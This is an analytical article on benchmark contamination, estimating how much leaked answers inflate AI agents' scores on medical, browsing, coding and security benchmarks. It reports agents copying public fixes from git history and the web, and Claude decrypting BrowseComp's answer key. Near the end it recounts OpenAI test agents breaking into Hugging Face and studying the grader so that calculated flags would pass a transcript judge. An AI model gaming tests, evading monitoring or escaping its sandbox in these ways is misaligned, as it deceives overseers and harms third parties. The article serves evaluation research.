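Wang and colleagues looked for leaks on the whole web, using six medical benchmarks with 6,803 questions in total. They had Tongyi Deep Research attempt every question because its transcripts show every search and every page. They used a different detector for each of three kinds of leak. The first compares the addresses of search results with a list of patterns to find results that point to benchmark material. The second finds pages that contain the question by measuring the longest passage that the page and the question share, as a fraction of the question's length. For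 the third, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro reads pages to find those that also give the answer. A page counts only if it has a long, word-for-word passage from the question with the correct answer attached, so a similar question about a patient of a different age doesn't count.

The address patterns are far too broad to be evidence of cheating. They include everything on GitHub and any address containing "test", "quiz" or "question", and they flagged at least one search result for 74% of the questions in MedMCQA, a benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams. The detector for answers is much stricter, and its counts are the ones that matter:

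| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Agent opened a page with the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 2025 | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |

Agents find MedMCQA answers unusually often because exam-preparation sites, forums and flashcard collections repeat its questions. Tongyi also averaged 16 steps per question on MedMCQA, compared with fewer than 7 on MedQA, so it had more chances to come across an answer. MedQA is the oldest of the six benchmarks but has one of the lower rates, so age alone doesn't explain the differences.

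The rate depends even more on the agent. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer 60 times. Step Deep Research, a commercial agent from China, did so 9 times. Wang and colleagues checked these agents by matching questions with the pages they had visited and then reading the matches themselves, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with Tongyi's 2.7%. Still, a different method of checking is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. (The study is less consistent about Valyu on PubMedQA, giving a leakage rate of 78% in its main text and 65 questions out of 100 in an appendix.)

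Agents should be more likely to find answers to BrowseComp, because its questions require long searches. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it both as a single agent and as a team, in which a coordinating agent without tools delegated the searching to subagents. In March 2026 the company corrected both scores after improving its detection of cheating. The new check flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions for the team (0.87%) and 3 for the single agent (0.24%).

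That comparison may exaggerate the difference. Anthropic describes the single agent's three cases as additional ones that its original check missed, so the single agent's full count could be higher. Of the team's 11 cases, nine were ordinary leaks and two were the runs in which the model decrypted the answer key, as The Decoder reported.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, October 2026) reports the highest leak rates for BrowseComp. It tested five openly available search agents and found leaks in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs. The study searched the transcripts for requests aimed at benchmark material, then used a language model to confirm that the returned text closely matched the question.

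Their transcripts also show where agents can read BrowseComp answers in plain text, and Claude's nine ordinary leaks probably came from similar places. One agent opened a copy on Hugging Face with a field labelled "gold_answer". Others found answers in the logs of another evaluation, in a file recording another agent's search, and in research papers that printed sample questions with the official answers. One answer was in the public data file of a different benchmark that had reused the question. Another was in a public note telling OpenAI about a spelling mistake in the answer key.

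Most of these pages exist because researchers shared their work openly. The spelling correction is especially awkward for advocates of openness, because one of their main reasons for publishing the answer key is to let outsiders correct it.

### How much the found answers add

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the leaked questions, accuracy on them fell by approximately 15%. They don't specify whether this is a relative fall or percentage points, but their chart plots the difference between two accuracies, so it's probably points. A 15% relative fall from any score below 100% would be less than 15 points.

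By the formula for score inflation, the effect on the whole score is then:

Humanity's Last Exam: 3.4% × 15 points = 0.5 points

GPQA: 2.8% × 15 points = 0.4 points

SimpleQA: 1.1% × 15 points = 0.2 points

These figures are rough because the drop in scores differed between agents and benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, half a percentage point is about 13 of the 2,500 questions.

The calculation covers only Hugging Face. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when Han and colleagues hid pages dated after each benchmark's release, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. Leaks on other sites may explain some of that fall, but the filter also hid newer pages unrelated to the benchmarks, so the fall isn't a measure of copying.

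Anthropic's corrections are smaller still. It blocked the leaked pages and reran the team's 11 questions, all of which the team had answered correctly the first time. The team got 8 right again, which lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The leak may not account for all three misses, because a system that gets 87% of questions right would be expected to miss one or two of any 11 on a second attempt.

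The single agent's score also fell by three questions, from 83.97% to 83.73%, but only because the company marked the agent's three cases wrong without rerunning them. Under the same rule, the team would have scored 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of the published 2.8. The choice of scoring rule therefore affected this comparison more than the leaks did.

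Anthropic had used a blocklist from the start on Humanity's Last Exam. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also read every transcript, and people checked the ones it flagged. The improved detection found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Pang and colleagues first tested five agents without such precautions. They then added filters that blocked Hugging Face datasets, GitHub repositories and any search or web address containing a benchmark's name. They also stopped the agents from reading answer files on the test computer.

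| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those, before → after filters | Whole score, before → after filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

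Agents-A1's score fell 5.1 points with the filters on, roughly ten times the effect that the Perplexity agents' results imply for Humanity's Last Exam. It had found leaks for about 142 questions and got about 130 of them right without the filters, but about 66 with them. The filters may have caused some of the drop by removing legitimate sources. But Apodex-mini's score barely fell under the same filters, so they don't seem to make the test much harder in general.

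The five agents stay in the same order after filtering, but Agents-A1 falls below Glasseeker-9B, the agent that Pang and colleagues built, which scored 61.6% with the filters on. However, Glasseeker could restart up to four times if it used up its 500 turns without answering. On first attempts alone it scored 54.5%, lower than Agents-A1's filtered score. The restarts added 7.1 points, more than leaked answers added for any of the five agents. A fair comparison would have to give both agents the same number of attempts as well as the same filters.

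A high leakage rate can also have little effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research found answers to 60 of its 100 MedQA questions and scored 99%, but it scored 97% without web search. That two-question gain includes any benefit from legitimate searches. Leaked answers can't add much to an agent's score when it already answers nearly every question correctly without search.

### Why comparing leaked questions with the rest can mislead

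We can use the results in *Glasseek* to check the shortcut of comparing an agent's accuracy on leaked questions with its accuracy on all the others. The table compares the difference between those two accuracies with the fall in accuracy that Pang and colleagues measured by filtering. The middle column is derived from their published scores.

| Agent | Leaked questions compared with the others | Fall on leaked questions after filtering |
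|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.6 points higher | 25.9 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 17.5 points higher | 11.5 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 22.6 points higher | 26.9 points |
| Apodex-mini | 17.4 points higher | 4.8 points |
| Agents-A1 | 31.8 points higher | 45.1 points |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the shortcut gives about a quarter of the measured effect. The agent found answers mainly to questions it would otherwise have struggled with, so the leak raised its accuracy on them only to slightly above normal. For Apodex-mini, the shortcut gives more than three times the measured effect, because the leaked questions were easier than average. Both figures are uncertain, since they rest on only about 27 leaked questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 42 for Apodex-mini. But the shortcut errs in both directions, which suggests that there is no simple way to correct it.

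The Perplexity agents' results on GPQA show the same problem. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the questions it had previously found there, even though the agents' accuracy had been no higher on leaked questions than on the rest.

The estimate of up to 4% inflation that Wang and colleagues give for Humanity's Last Exam seems to depend on this shortcut. They don't show the calculation, but one subtraction in their results matches it:

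accuracy on all 149 questions = 37 / 149 = 24.8%

accuracy on the 77 questions with no suspicious search result = 16 / 77 = 20.8%

difference = about 4 points

Copied answers can't explain this. The agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, and it got all three right. Even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong, seeing the answers raised its score by only 3 / 149, or 2.0 percentage points. For 66 questions, which make up most of the suspicious side of the comparison, the agent only received a search result with a suspicious address, such as one on GitHub. The study reports that such results don't reliably improve accuracy.

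The difference could also easily be chance. The agent got 29% of the 72 suspicious questions right and 21% of the other 77, a gap of about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The same subtraction gives an implausible result on MedMCQA, the benchmark where the agent found the most answers. It scored 87.3% overall and 90.2% on questions with no suspicious result, which would mean that leaks lowered its score by 2.9 points.

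A better estimate for MedMCQA starts from the 507 questions (24.3%) whose answers the agent opened. It got 94.9% of these right. If it would have scored 84.9% on them without the leaks, as it did on the other questions, the leaks inflated its overall score by 24.3% × 10.0, or 2.4 points. If it would have scored only 72.5%, its overall accuracy without web search, the inflation is 5.4 points. Only a rerun with those pages blocked could show which estimate is closer, and the true figure could lie outside this range if the leaked questions are unusually hard or easy. But MedMCQA was probably affected more than Humanity's Last Exam, which had the headline figure.

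Wang and colleagues also compare the agent's provisional answers just before and just after it opened a page with the solution. On MedQA, 8% were correct before and 90% after. However, the study counts a step with no provisional answer as wrong, and the same agent eventually answers 89% of MedQA questions correctly with web search turned off. Much of the jump therefore probably comes from questions the agent hadn't yet answered but would have got right anyway.

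The step-by-step data are better evidence that agents use what they find. The study estimates that once an agent had opened a page with the solution, its chance of reaching the right answer at any given step was between 2.2 and 8.9 times as high, depending on the benchmark, though the upper figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam and is based on three leaked questions. Opening a page with the question alone had no consistent effect on that chance, but on most of the benchmarks it made the agent more likely to soon open a page with the answer.

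A full transcript doesn't always show whether a leak changed the score. In one BrowseComp run, an agent remarked that its question probably came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found the official answer. Pang and colleagues note that it had already worked out the same answer from independent sources, so finding the key may not have changed its score, even though it was clearly looking for it.

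### When a small average matters

Half a point is unimportant when one agent leads another by ten, but it matters more near the top of a leaderboard, where leads can be small. Han and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which led the company's smaller o4-mini by only 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Inflation can change such a ranking only if it differs between agents, and on BrowseComp the difference reached 5 points between Agents-A1 and Apodex-mini.

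Unequal precautions can have the same effect. If a developer compares its own agent's score with rivals' scores, and only one side's searches were filtered, the unfiltered side has an unfair advantage. The main results table in *Glasseek* mixes filtered scores from its creators' own runs with scores that other developers reported under their own settings, so readers can't tell how much leaks contribute to some of the gaps.

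Leaks also matter more on a subset of hard questions. Agents-A1 got about 528 BrowseComp questions wrong when filters blocked the leaks, but at least 64 of those had counted as correct without the filters. On a test of only these questions, removing the filters would have raised its score from 0% to at least 12%.

The effect on older benchmarks depends on how hard they still are. Copies accumulate, but strong agents can eventually answer most of the questions without them, as Gemini can on MedQA. The effect is largest for benchmarks that have been public for years and are still hard for agents. Takedowns can slow the spread of copies. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or gated, so nobody can repeat their measurement exactly. In September 2026, Anthropic was still publishing a blocklist for that exam in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and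 Claude Mythos 5.1.

Longer runs increase the risk for a simple reason. Suppose each search has a 0.05% chance of turning up a page with the answer, independently of the others. The chance of finding one at some point is then:

20 searches: 1 − 0.9995^20 = 1.0%

200 searches: 1 − 0.9995^200 = 9.5%

Real searches aren't independent, and an agent that starts looking for the benchmark itself is much more likely to find the answers. Agents usually search longest when they are stuck, so the extra leaks occur on questions they would probably have got wrong. Longer searches therefore increase both the number of leaks and the average gain from each one. A leak rate measured on short runs in 2025 may be a poor guide to the rate for a team of agents that searches for hours.

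Still, none of these measurements is a strong reason to hide every answer key. For most of the agents, ordinary filters changed the score by less than a point, and other testing choices can change it more, as Glasseeker's restarts did. Memory also has a large effect on scores, and search filters can't remove it. Pang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions with no access to the web or local files.

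Creators have more reason to keep answers secret when they write new questions to separate the leading agents by a point or two. They can't predict how often a future agent will find a public answer key, and a key that barely affects one agent's score may add several points to the next one's. Hiding the key would achieve little for questions taken from medical exams, because the revision sites would still have the answers.

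## Coding and security benchmarks whose solutions were already public

Many coding and security benchmarks have the same problem as the medical exams. Other people published the bug fixes behind SWE-bench and the walkthroughs for Cybench's challenges, and the benchmarks' creators can't take them offline.

Agents copy mostly from those original solutions. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post from the maker of the Cursor coding tool, Jain describes a language model's audit of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The agent found the official fix on the public web in 57% of the runs, and in the project history that came with the task in 9%. Jain mentions only a few cases in which an agent used a copy of the benchmark's own files, so a private answer key would have prevented very little of this copying.

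### How a repaired bug becomes a task

SWE-bench's creators collected its bugs and repairs rather than writing them. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from twelve popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Epoch AI, a research group that also runs benchmarks. The creators gathered changes to these projects, along with public reports, called "issues", of the bugs that the changes repaired. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it and it also modified the project's tests.

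The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the change, and must write its own repair that passes the tests. The reference solution and the tests were both on GitHub before the benchmark's creators published anything. The projects keep them there because programmers need a record of why the code changed.

Choosing newer bugs makes it less likely that a model saw the repair in training, but an agent can still find the repair by searching. A bug can become a task of this kind only after someone has repaired it and written the tests, so the solution is always online before the task exists.

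An agent could also find some repairs in a task's git history without going online. To build a task, the benchmark's creators copy the project and set its files back to the version before the repair, but git keeps the later versions unless someone deletes them. SWE-bench's creators had written code to delete them, but in 2025 users discovered that it had missed some.

The maintainers released new environments without the later history and, according to Jain, cleaned up further in early 2026. But many testers had their own copies of the old environments, and other benchmarks had the same flaw. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the clean-up code for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, worked only on Python projects. For the rest, it cut the link to the online project but left the stored history intact. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reports in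 its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four coding benchmarks it used were vulnerable through leaked history or web search. Poolside repaired the environments and sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found that agents in some set-ups of SWE-bench Verified read the human repair in the project's history and copied it. The researchers also found issues that described the repair word for word, including which files to change. No restriction on the agent can fix those tasks, because the task description contains the solution.

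### How much the exposed repairs added

When users reported the exposed history in 2025, the SWE-bench team said it had affected a tiny fraction of runs, based on a quick, preliminary search of old transcripts. CAISI's review of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt at each of 498 tasks, supports that estimate for the models of the time. Claude Opus 4 sometimes saw later changes in the history but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 used newer code from the internet to solve two tasks, which added at most 0.4 percentage points to its score.

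The effect was much larger for models released in 2026. Three teams ran the same models with and without access to the repairs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) and *Claw-SWE-Bench* removed only the later history. Jain removed the whole history during the run and blocked the web, except for sites that supply software packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Removed | Fall in score | Measured by |
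|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Later history | 6.9 points | *Dissecting model behavior* |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Later history | 3.7 points | *Dissecting model behavior* |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | Later history | 3.3 points | *Dissecting model behavior* |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | Later history | 8.0 points | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | Later history | 5.0 points | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |
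| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | History and most of the web | Under 1 point | Jain |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | History and most of the web | 14.1 points | Jain |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | History and most of the web | 20.7 points | Jain |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in one study but less than 1 point in the other, even though the latter took away more. The teams used different harnesses, and Jain notes that the size of the gap also depends on the prompt. For instance, agents tried to copy more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. A gap measured in one set-up may therefore not carry over to another tester's runs.

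The copying that the study counted also can't explain the whole 6.9-point fall. Claude Opus 4.6 opened the official repair in 4.67% of tasks, which could add at most 4.67 points to its score, even if it would have failed all of those tasks without help. The agent may have read some repairs in ways that the study missed, and some of the fall may be chance.

Jain's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 give a rough idea of how much the agent needed the repairs it found. It passed 87.1% of tasks, and in 63% of those successes it had retrieved the repair instead of working it out:

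tasks passed with a retrieved repair = 63% × 87.1% = 55% of all tasks

fall in score without access = 87.1 − 73.0 = 14.1 points

share of the 55% that it failed without access = 14.1 / 55 = 26%

So the agent could probably have solved about three quarters of these tasks by itself, assuming the restrictions did no other harm, such as hiding useful documentation. Counting the runs with copying would greatly overstate the score inflation here, as it would have for the medical questions that Gemini could answer without search.

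The inflation was still large enough to change rankings. These are four of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest reported effort setting:

| Model | Open run | Restricted run |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer drops from first to last of the four, and Claude Opus 4.6 rises from last to first. The benchmark has only 300 tasks, so gaps of a point or two could easily be chance. Composer's drop from 2.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind is harder to explain by chance.

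Cursor has an interest in this argument because it uses a closed benchmark of its own. But it published a result that made its own model, Composer, look worse, which makes the finding more credible.

Access to the solutions doesn't help every agent. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding model whose training environment blocked attempts to look up solutions. When its creators lifted the block during testing, its score fell slightly. They think the model had never learnt to use such access.

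### Hacking challenges and command-line tasks

CAISI checked transcripts of at least eleven models attempting Cybench's 40 hacking challenges to see whether agents had found flags or walkthroughs online. It confirmed three cases of GPT-5 solving a challenge this way, one of o3 doing so, and none for the other models.

CAISI concludes that GPT-5 succeeded at this more often than its predecessor, o3. But four cases are too few to show a trend, and the number of attempts per task varied between models. If GPT-5 attempted each challenge once, finding three flags could have raised its score by at most 7.5 points, or by at most 0.75 points if it made ten attempts at each. The review may also have missed some cases.

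Benchmarks based on known software flaws have similar problems, because software makers normally publish fixes so that users can protect themselves. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent asked to fix a flaw in a program that removes malicious code from web pages. The researchers had deliberately left the project's full history in place for this run. The agent looked for the original fix before editing any code, and found the exact change it needed with a single search of the history.

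Deleting only the later history may not be enough for these tasks, because if a flaw was fixed once and then returned, the older repair may also contain the answer. The researchers' standard set-up therefore deletes the entire history. This deprives the agent of some legitimate help, since programmers often read old changes to find out why code exists.

An agent may also remember public details of a flaw from training. In a CVE-Bench transcript that Mohl and colleagues reviewed, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key built into the vulnerable program without first looking for it. Neither the human reviewer nor the two models that checked the transcript were sure that this was a violation. A human security expert might know the key too.

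Public solutions to benchmark tasks can turn up in unexpected places. Appen's *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* recounts a case that Poolside published in May 2026. An agent using GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 searched for the commands from a particular speedrun that matched its task. A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible, and the player who recorded those commands may not have known about the benchmark. Appen, which sells evaluation services and worked with Poolside on detecting such behaviour, notes that the case doesn't show that OpenAI trained its model to exploit the test.

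The Terminal-Bench team says that finding solutions on the internet is the most common loophole agents use on its benchmark. It now requires a transcript for every successful attempt and gives a score of zero if the agent found the solution online. The team found that one agent had repeatedly downloaded solutions and saved them in its own instruction file before starting work.

### Whether stronger models copy more

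AISI's finding that every model sometimes tried to cheat, published in July 2026, comes from cybersecurity tests of five models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

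These figures include failed attempts and many kinds of rule-breaking, such as attacking a system outside the task. AISI lists searching the internet for solutions as a common kind, but its text doesn't say what share of the total it made up. The rates in the table are therefore upper limits on the rates of solution searches that AISI's monitor detected. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions more than the other models did.

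AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. But in an experiment cited by NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more on them.

On SWE-bench Pro, the rate of confirmed cheating rose and then fell across successive models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) looked for deliberate cheating in successful runs, and most of what it found on coding tasks was copying from project histories. It compared each developer's models on tasks that all of them had passed. Among Anthropic's models, the share of tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11%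 for Claude Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the newest models have learnt not to copy, though they may have. The study used runs that Scale AI had already collected, and these differed in whether the agent could reach the history or the internet, so some models may have copied less because they couldn't reach the repairs. The newest models also passed fewer tasks, possibly because agents that stopped copying failed some of them. Failed tasks drop out of the comparison, but this explains only a small part of the fall in the copying rate of Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%.

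These findings are compatible, because AISI counted attempts whereas Luo and colleagues counted successes. Finding the right repair in a large project takes skill, so a stronger agent could succeed more often than a weaker one without trying more often. The impossible benchmarks instead measure what an agent does when honest work can't succeed.

Published results can still be accurate when agents frequently try to cheat. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected the results it reports, because people check the transcripts. Testers who don't check transcripts lack this reason to trust their scores, whether or not the benchmark's creators published an answer key.

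### New tasks, altered tasks or restricted runs

Keeping the answer key private still protects whatever the creators wrote themselves. The Terminal-Bench team removed one agent from its leaderboard because the agent's developers had stored encrypted solutions inside it, and another because its developers had uploaded the test files with it. Keeping the solutions and tests secret would have made both harder. But *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that 28 of the 89 tasks were revised in a later version of the benchmark after community review, which depended on outsiders being able to examine the tasks.

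When a benchmark's solutions were public from the start, its creators are better off writing new tasks, altering the old ones so that the public solutions no longer work, or relying on testers to keep agents away from those solutions.

New tasks allow agents the most freedom during the test. Jain prefers code from private projects because an agent can then use the web and the project's history as it would in real work, without finding a published fix. CAISI has added private tasks to its own version of CVE-Bench. But if a private task uses a publicly known flaw, only the task's wording and grader are secret, since articles about the flaw may still explain how to exploit it.

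Switching to another benchmark with public repairs doesn't stop agents from finding the solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later because of faulty tasks. Even if the tasks had been sound, agents could have looked up the repairs for the public part of SWE-bench Pro on GitHub.

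Altering a task takes less work than writing a new one, but small changes often leave the old solution useful. If creators give a hacking challenge a new flag, an agent that copies the old flag will fail, but it can still follow the walkthrough to reach the new one. Rewording a bug report, as Tencent did, makes the original discussion harder to find but doesn't change the fix. Creators could also add a new bug to working code. An agent could then look up the project's public code and restore the original lines, unless the creators had changed the surrounding code so much that those lines no longer fit.

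Restricted runs let researchers keep using years of real repairs without creating new tasks, but they also remove some legitimate information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) blocked web access even though some bug reports link to pages or images that an agent might need, because it treated leaks as the greater risk. It also disallowed commands for reading the project's history and, where these couldn't be disabled, counted any successful run that used them as a failure. That rule catches copying, but it also penalises an agent that was only checking how the code used to work.

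Testers can easily block one way of finding a solution and miss another. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task whose history their software had cleaned. Repeating the earlier agent's steps no longer revealed the solution, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. Testers should therefore run new agents after each repair and read their transcripts.

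In another task, from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, agents had to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot. Three models each found an existing description at a different web address. Blocking one address would have stopped only one model, so Luo and colleagues cut off internet access. Each model then made three attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded. The task was still possible without copying, but much harder than it had first appeared.

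Restrictions also can't remove what a model remembers from training. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) asked models to identify which files a repair had changed, with so little information that the task should have been impossible. They were six times better on SWE-bench Verified than on the comparison tasks, which suggests that they had seen many of the benchmark's repairs before. Even an offline test of such a model can't show how well it would fix an unfamiliar bug. To measure that, benchmark creators need tasks whose solutions weren't public when the model was trained.

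## Whether hidden answers stay hidden from capable agents

New tasks with private solutions are useful only as long as the solutions stay private. Two incidents in 2026 are weaker evidence than they seem that such solutions will get out. In March, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had decrypted the answers to BrowseComp during a test, but BrowseComp's creators had published the password along with the answers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing copied private files connected with security benchmarks, but most of the agents were mainly looking for information about how the grader worked.

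### How Claude found the BrowseComp answers

Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers while working on two of BrowseComp's 1,266 tasks, both times as a team of agents. It started with ordinary web searches and changed its approach only after hundreds of them had failed. In one case, according to The Decoder, it used about 30 million tokens and searched dozens of websites in twelve languages.

The question was so specific that Claude suspected it was contrived. Claude considered whether someone had written an unanswerable question to see if an AI would admit it had no answer. It then guessed that the question came from GAIA, checked 122 of GAIA's public questions and ruled that out. After going through other benchmarks it knew of, it sent subagents to search for BrowseComp and its method of encryption.

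Claude's web tool couldn't process the encrypted file's format, so Claude looked for another copy and found one on Hugging Face that it could read. The answers in that copy were also encrypted, but the readable format removed the last obstacle, and Claude wrote a short program that decrypted all 1,266 of them. In one run it confirmed the answer with a normal web search, and in the other it submitted the decrypted answer directly.

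Claude tried the same approach on 16 other tasks and failed. Login requirements blocked six attempts and file formats stopped three more, according to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*. In four cases, Claude abandoned the search for the answer to look for the benchmark, and never gave a usable response.

Claude tried to get the answer key in 18 tasks, or 1.4% of the benchmark, and succeeded in two. Succeeding in all 18 would have raised its score by at most 1.4 percentage points. Anthropic sees the 18 runs as a reproducible pattern, but they all come from one model, so other agents may try this more or less often.

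### Whether the answers were secret

The security blog flyingpenguin objects that Claude didn't crack any encryption. Each row of OpenAI's data file contains an encrypted question, an encrypted answer and a canary string that serves as the password. OpenAI also published the five lines of code that use it, under a licence that lets anyone copy them. The blog calls this obfuscation and criticises Anthropic for not mentioning that the password was in the same file as the answers.

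The blog is right about the cryptography. Claude's success is not evidence that an agent can read a file whose password is secret, and published passwords were only meant to stop crawlers.

Identifying the benchmark was harder than decrypting the answers. Because the questions were encrypted too, Claude first had to suspect that its task came from a benchmark and work out which one. BrowseComp's main protection against agents was that they probably wouldn't consider where a question came from, and creators can't count on that when the questions don't resemble anything a normal user would ask.

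Because the canary string is the password, anyone who copies the complete file also copies the password. flyingpenguin points out that several later benchmarks, including *BrowseComp-Plus*, reuse the scheme and publish their own decryption scripts. An agent can therefore find the method in several places.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic doesn't consider the behaviour a safety problem, because nobody had restricted how Claude could search. The company changed the test run to block search results containing any variation of the name "BrowseComp", which makes it harder for an agent to find the file even if it guesses correctly.

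### What OpenAI's agents copied

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents capture flags by exploiting known software flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. ExploitGym's maintainers did not help run OpenAI's test.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It originally described the only customer content reached as "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets" (quoted in Axios' *Scoop*). Three days later, the company weakened this claim (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The corrected version refers to five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the two benchmarks' challenges and solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging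 Face*). Hugging Face hasn't said that every file was a genuine answer key.

Some of the material was certainly private. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents downloading a 16 MB private archive of CyberGym and a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. CyberGym is the older collection from which ExploitGym took hundreds of tasks. The report doesn't specify how much of either download was solutions. Another agent read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

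Copying the files also made them less private. One agent uploaded an encrypted copy of the smaller archive to a public dataset, and another posted a few rows from a private dataset in a public one. The owners can't be sure who else has seen this material, so the safest course is to treat it as leaked and replace any tasks that depend on it.

### What the agents were looking for

The usual account is that the agents broke in to steal the answers. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) wrote that the model broke in to "cheat on the test by stealing the answers". OpenAI (2026) had announced the day before that its models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database and were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Hugging Face also concluded that the models were trying to steal solutions.

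In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that this was only part of the explanation. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack mainly from records of what the agents did, which are weaker evidence of why they did it.

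ExploitGym generated its expected answers, called flags, from a formula that combined details of each task with a default value. Agents worked out the formula within hours, partly from public material, and one agent that had extracted its real flag confirmed that the formula gave the same result. After that, any agent that knew the method could calculate its own flag.

OpenAI's test checked only whether the flag was right, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received perfect scores. They didn't, because they had read about the transcript-reading judge in the ExploitGym paper. They wrongly assumed OpenAI was using one too, and expected it to disqualify calculated flags.

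The agents therefore looked for ways to make a calculated flag look honestly earned, which required knowing how the grader worked. Some also aimed to remove the evidence that they had seen the flag too early. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way.

The agents first looked for Hugging Face logins to get transcripts rather than an answer key. The transcripts showed another model, GLM-5, attempting CyberGym tasks, and were in a gated dataset whose owner approved access requests by hand. One agent thought they might contain useful information and asked other agents for a login.

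Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
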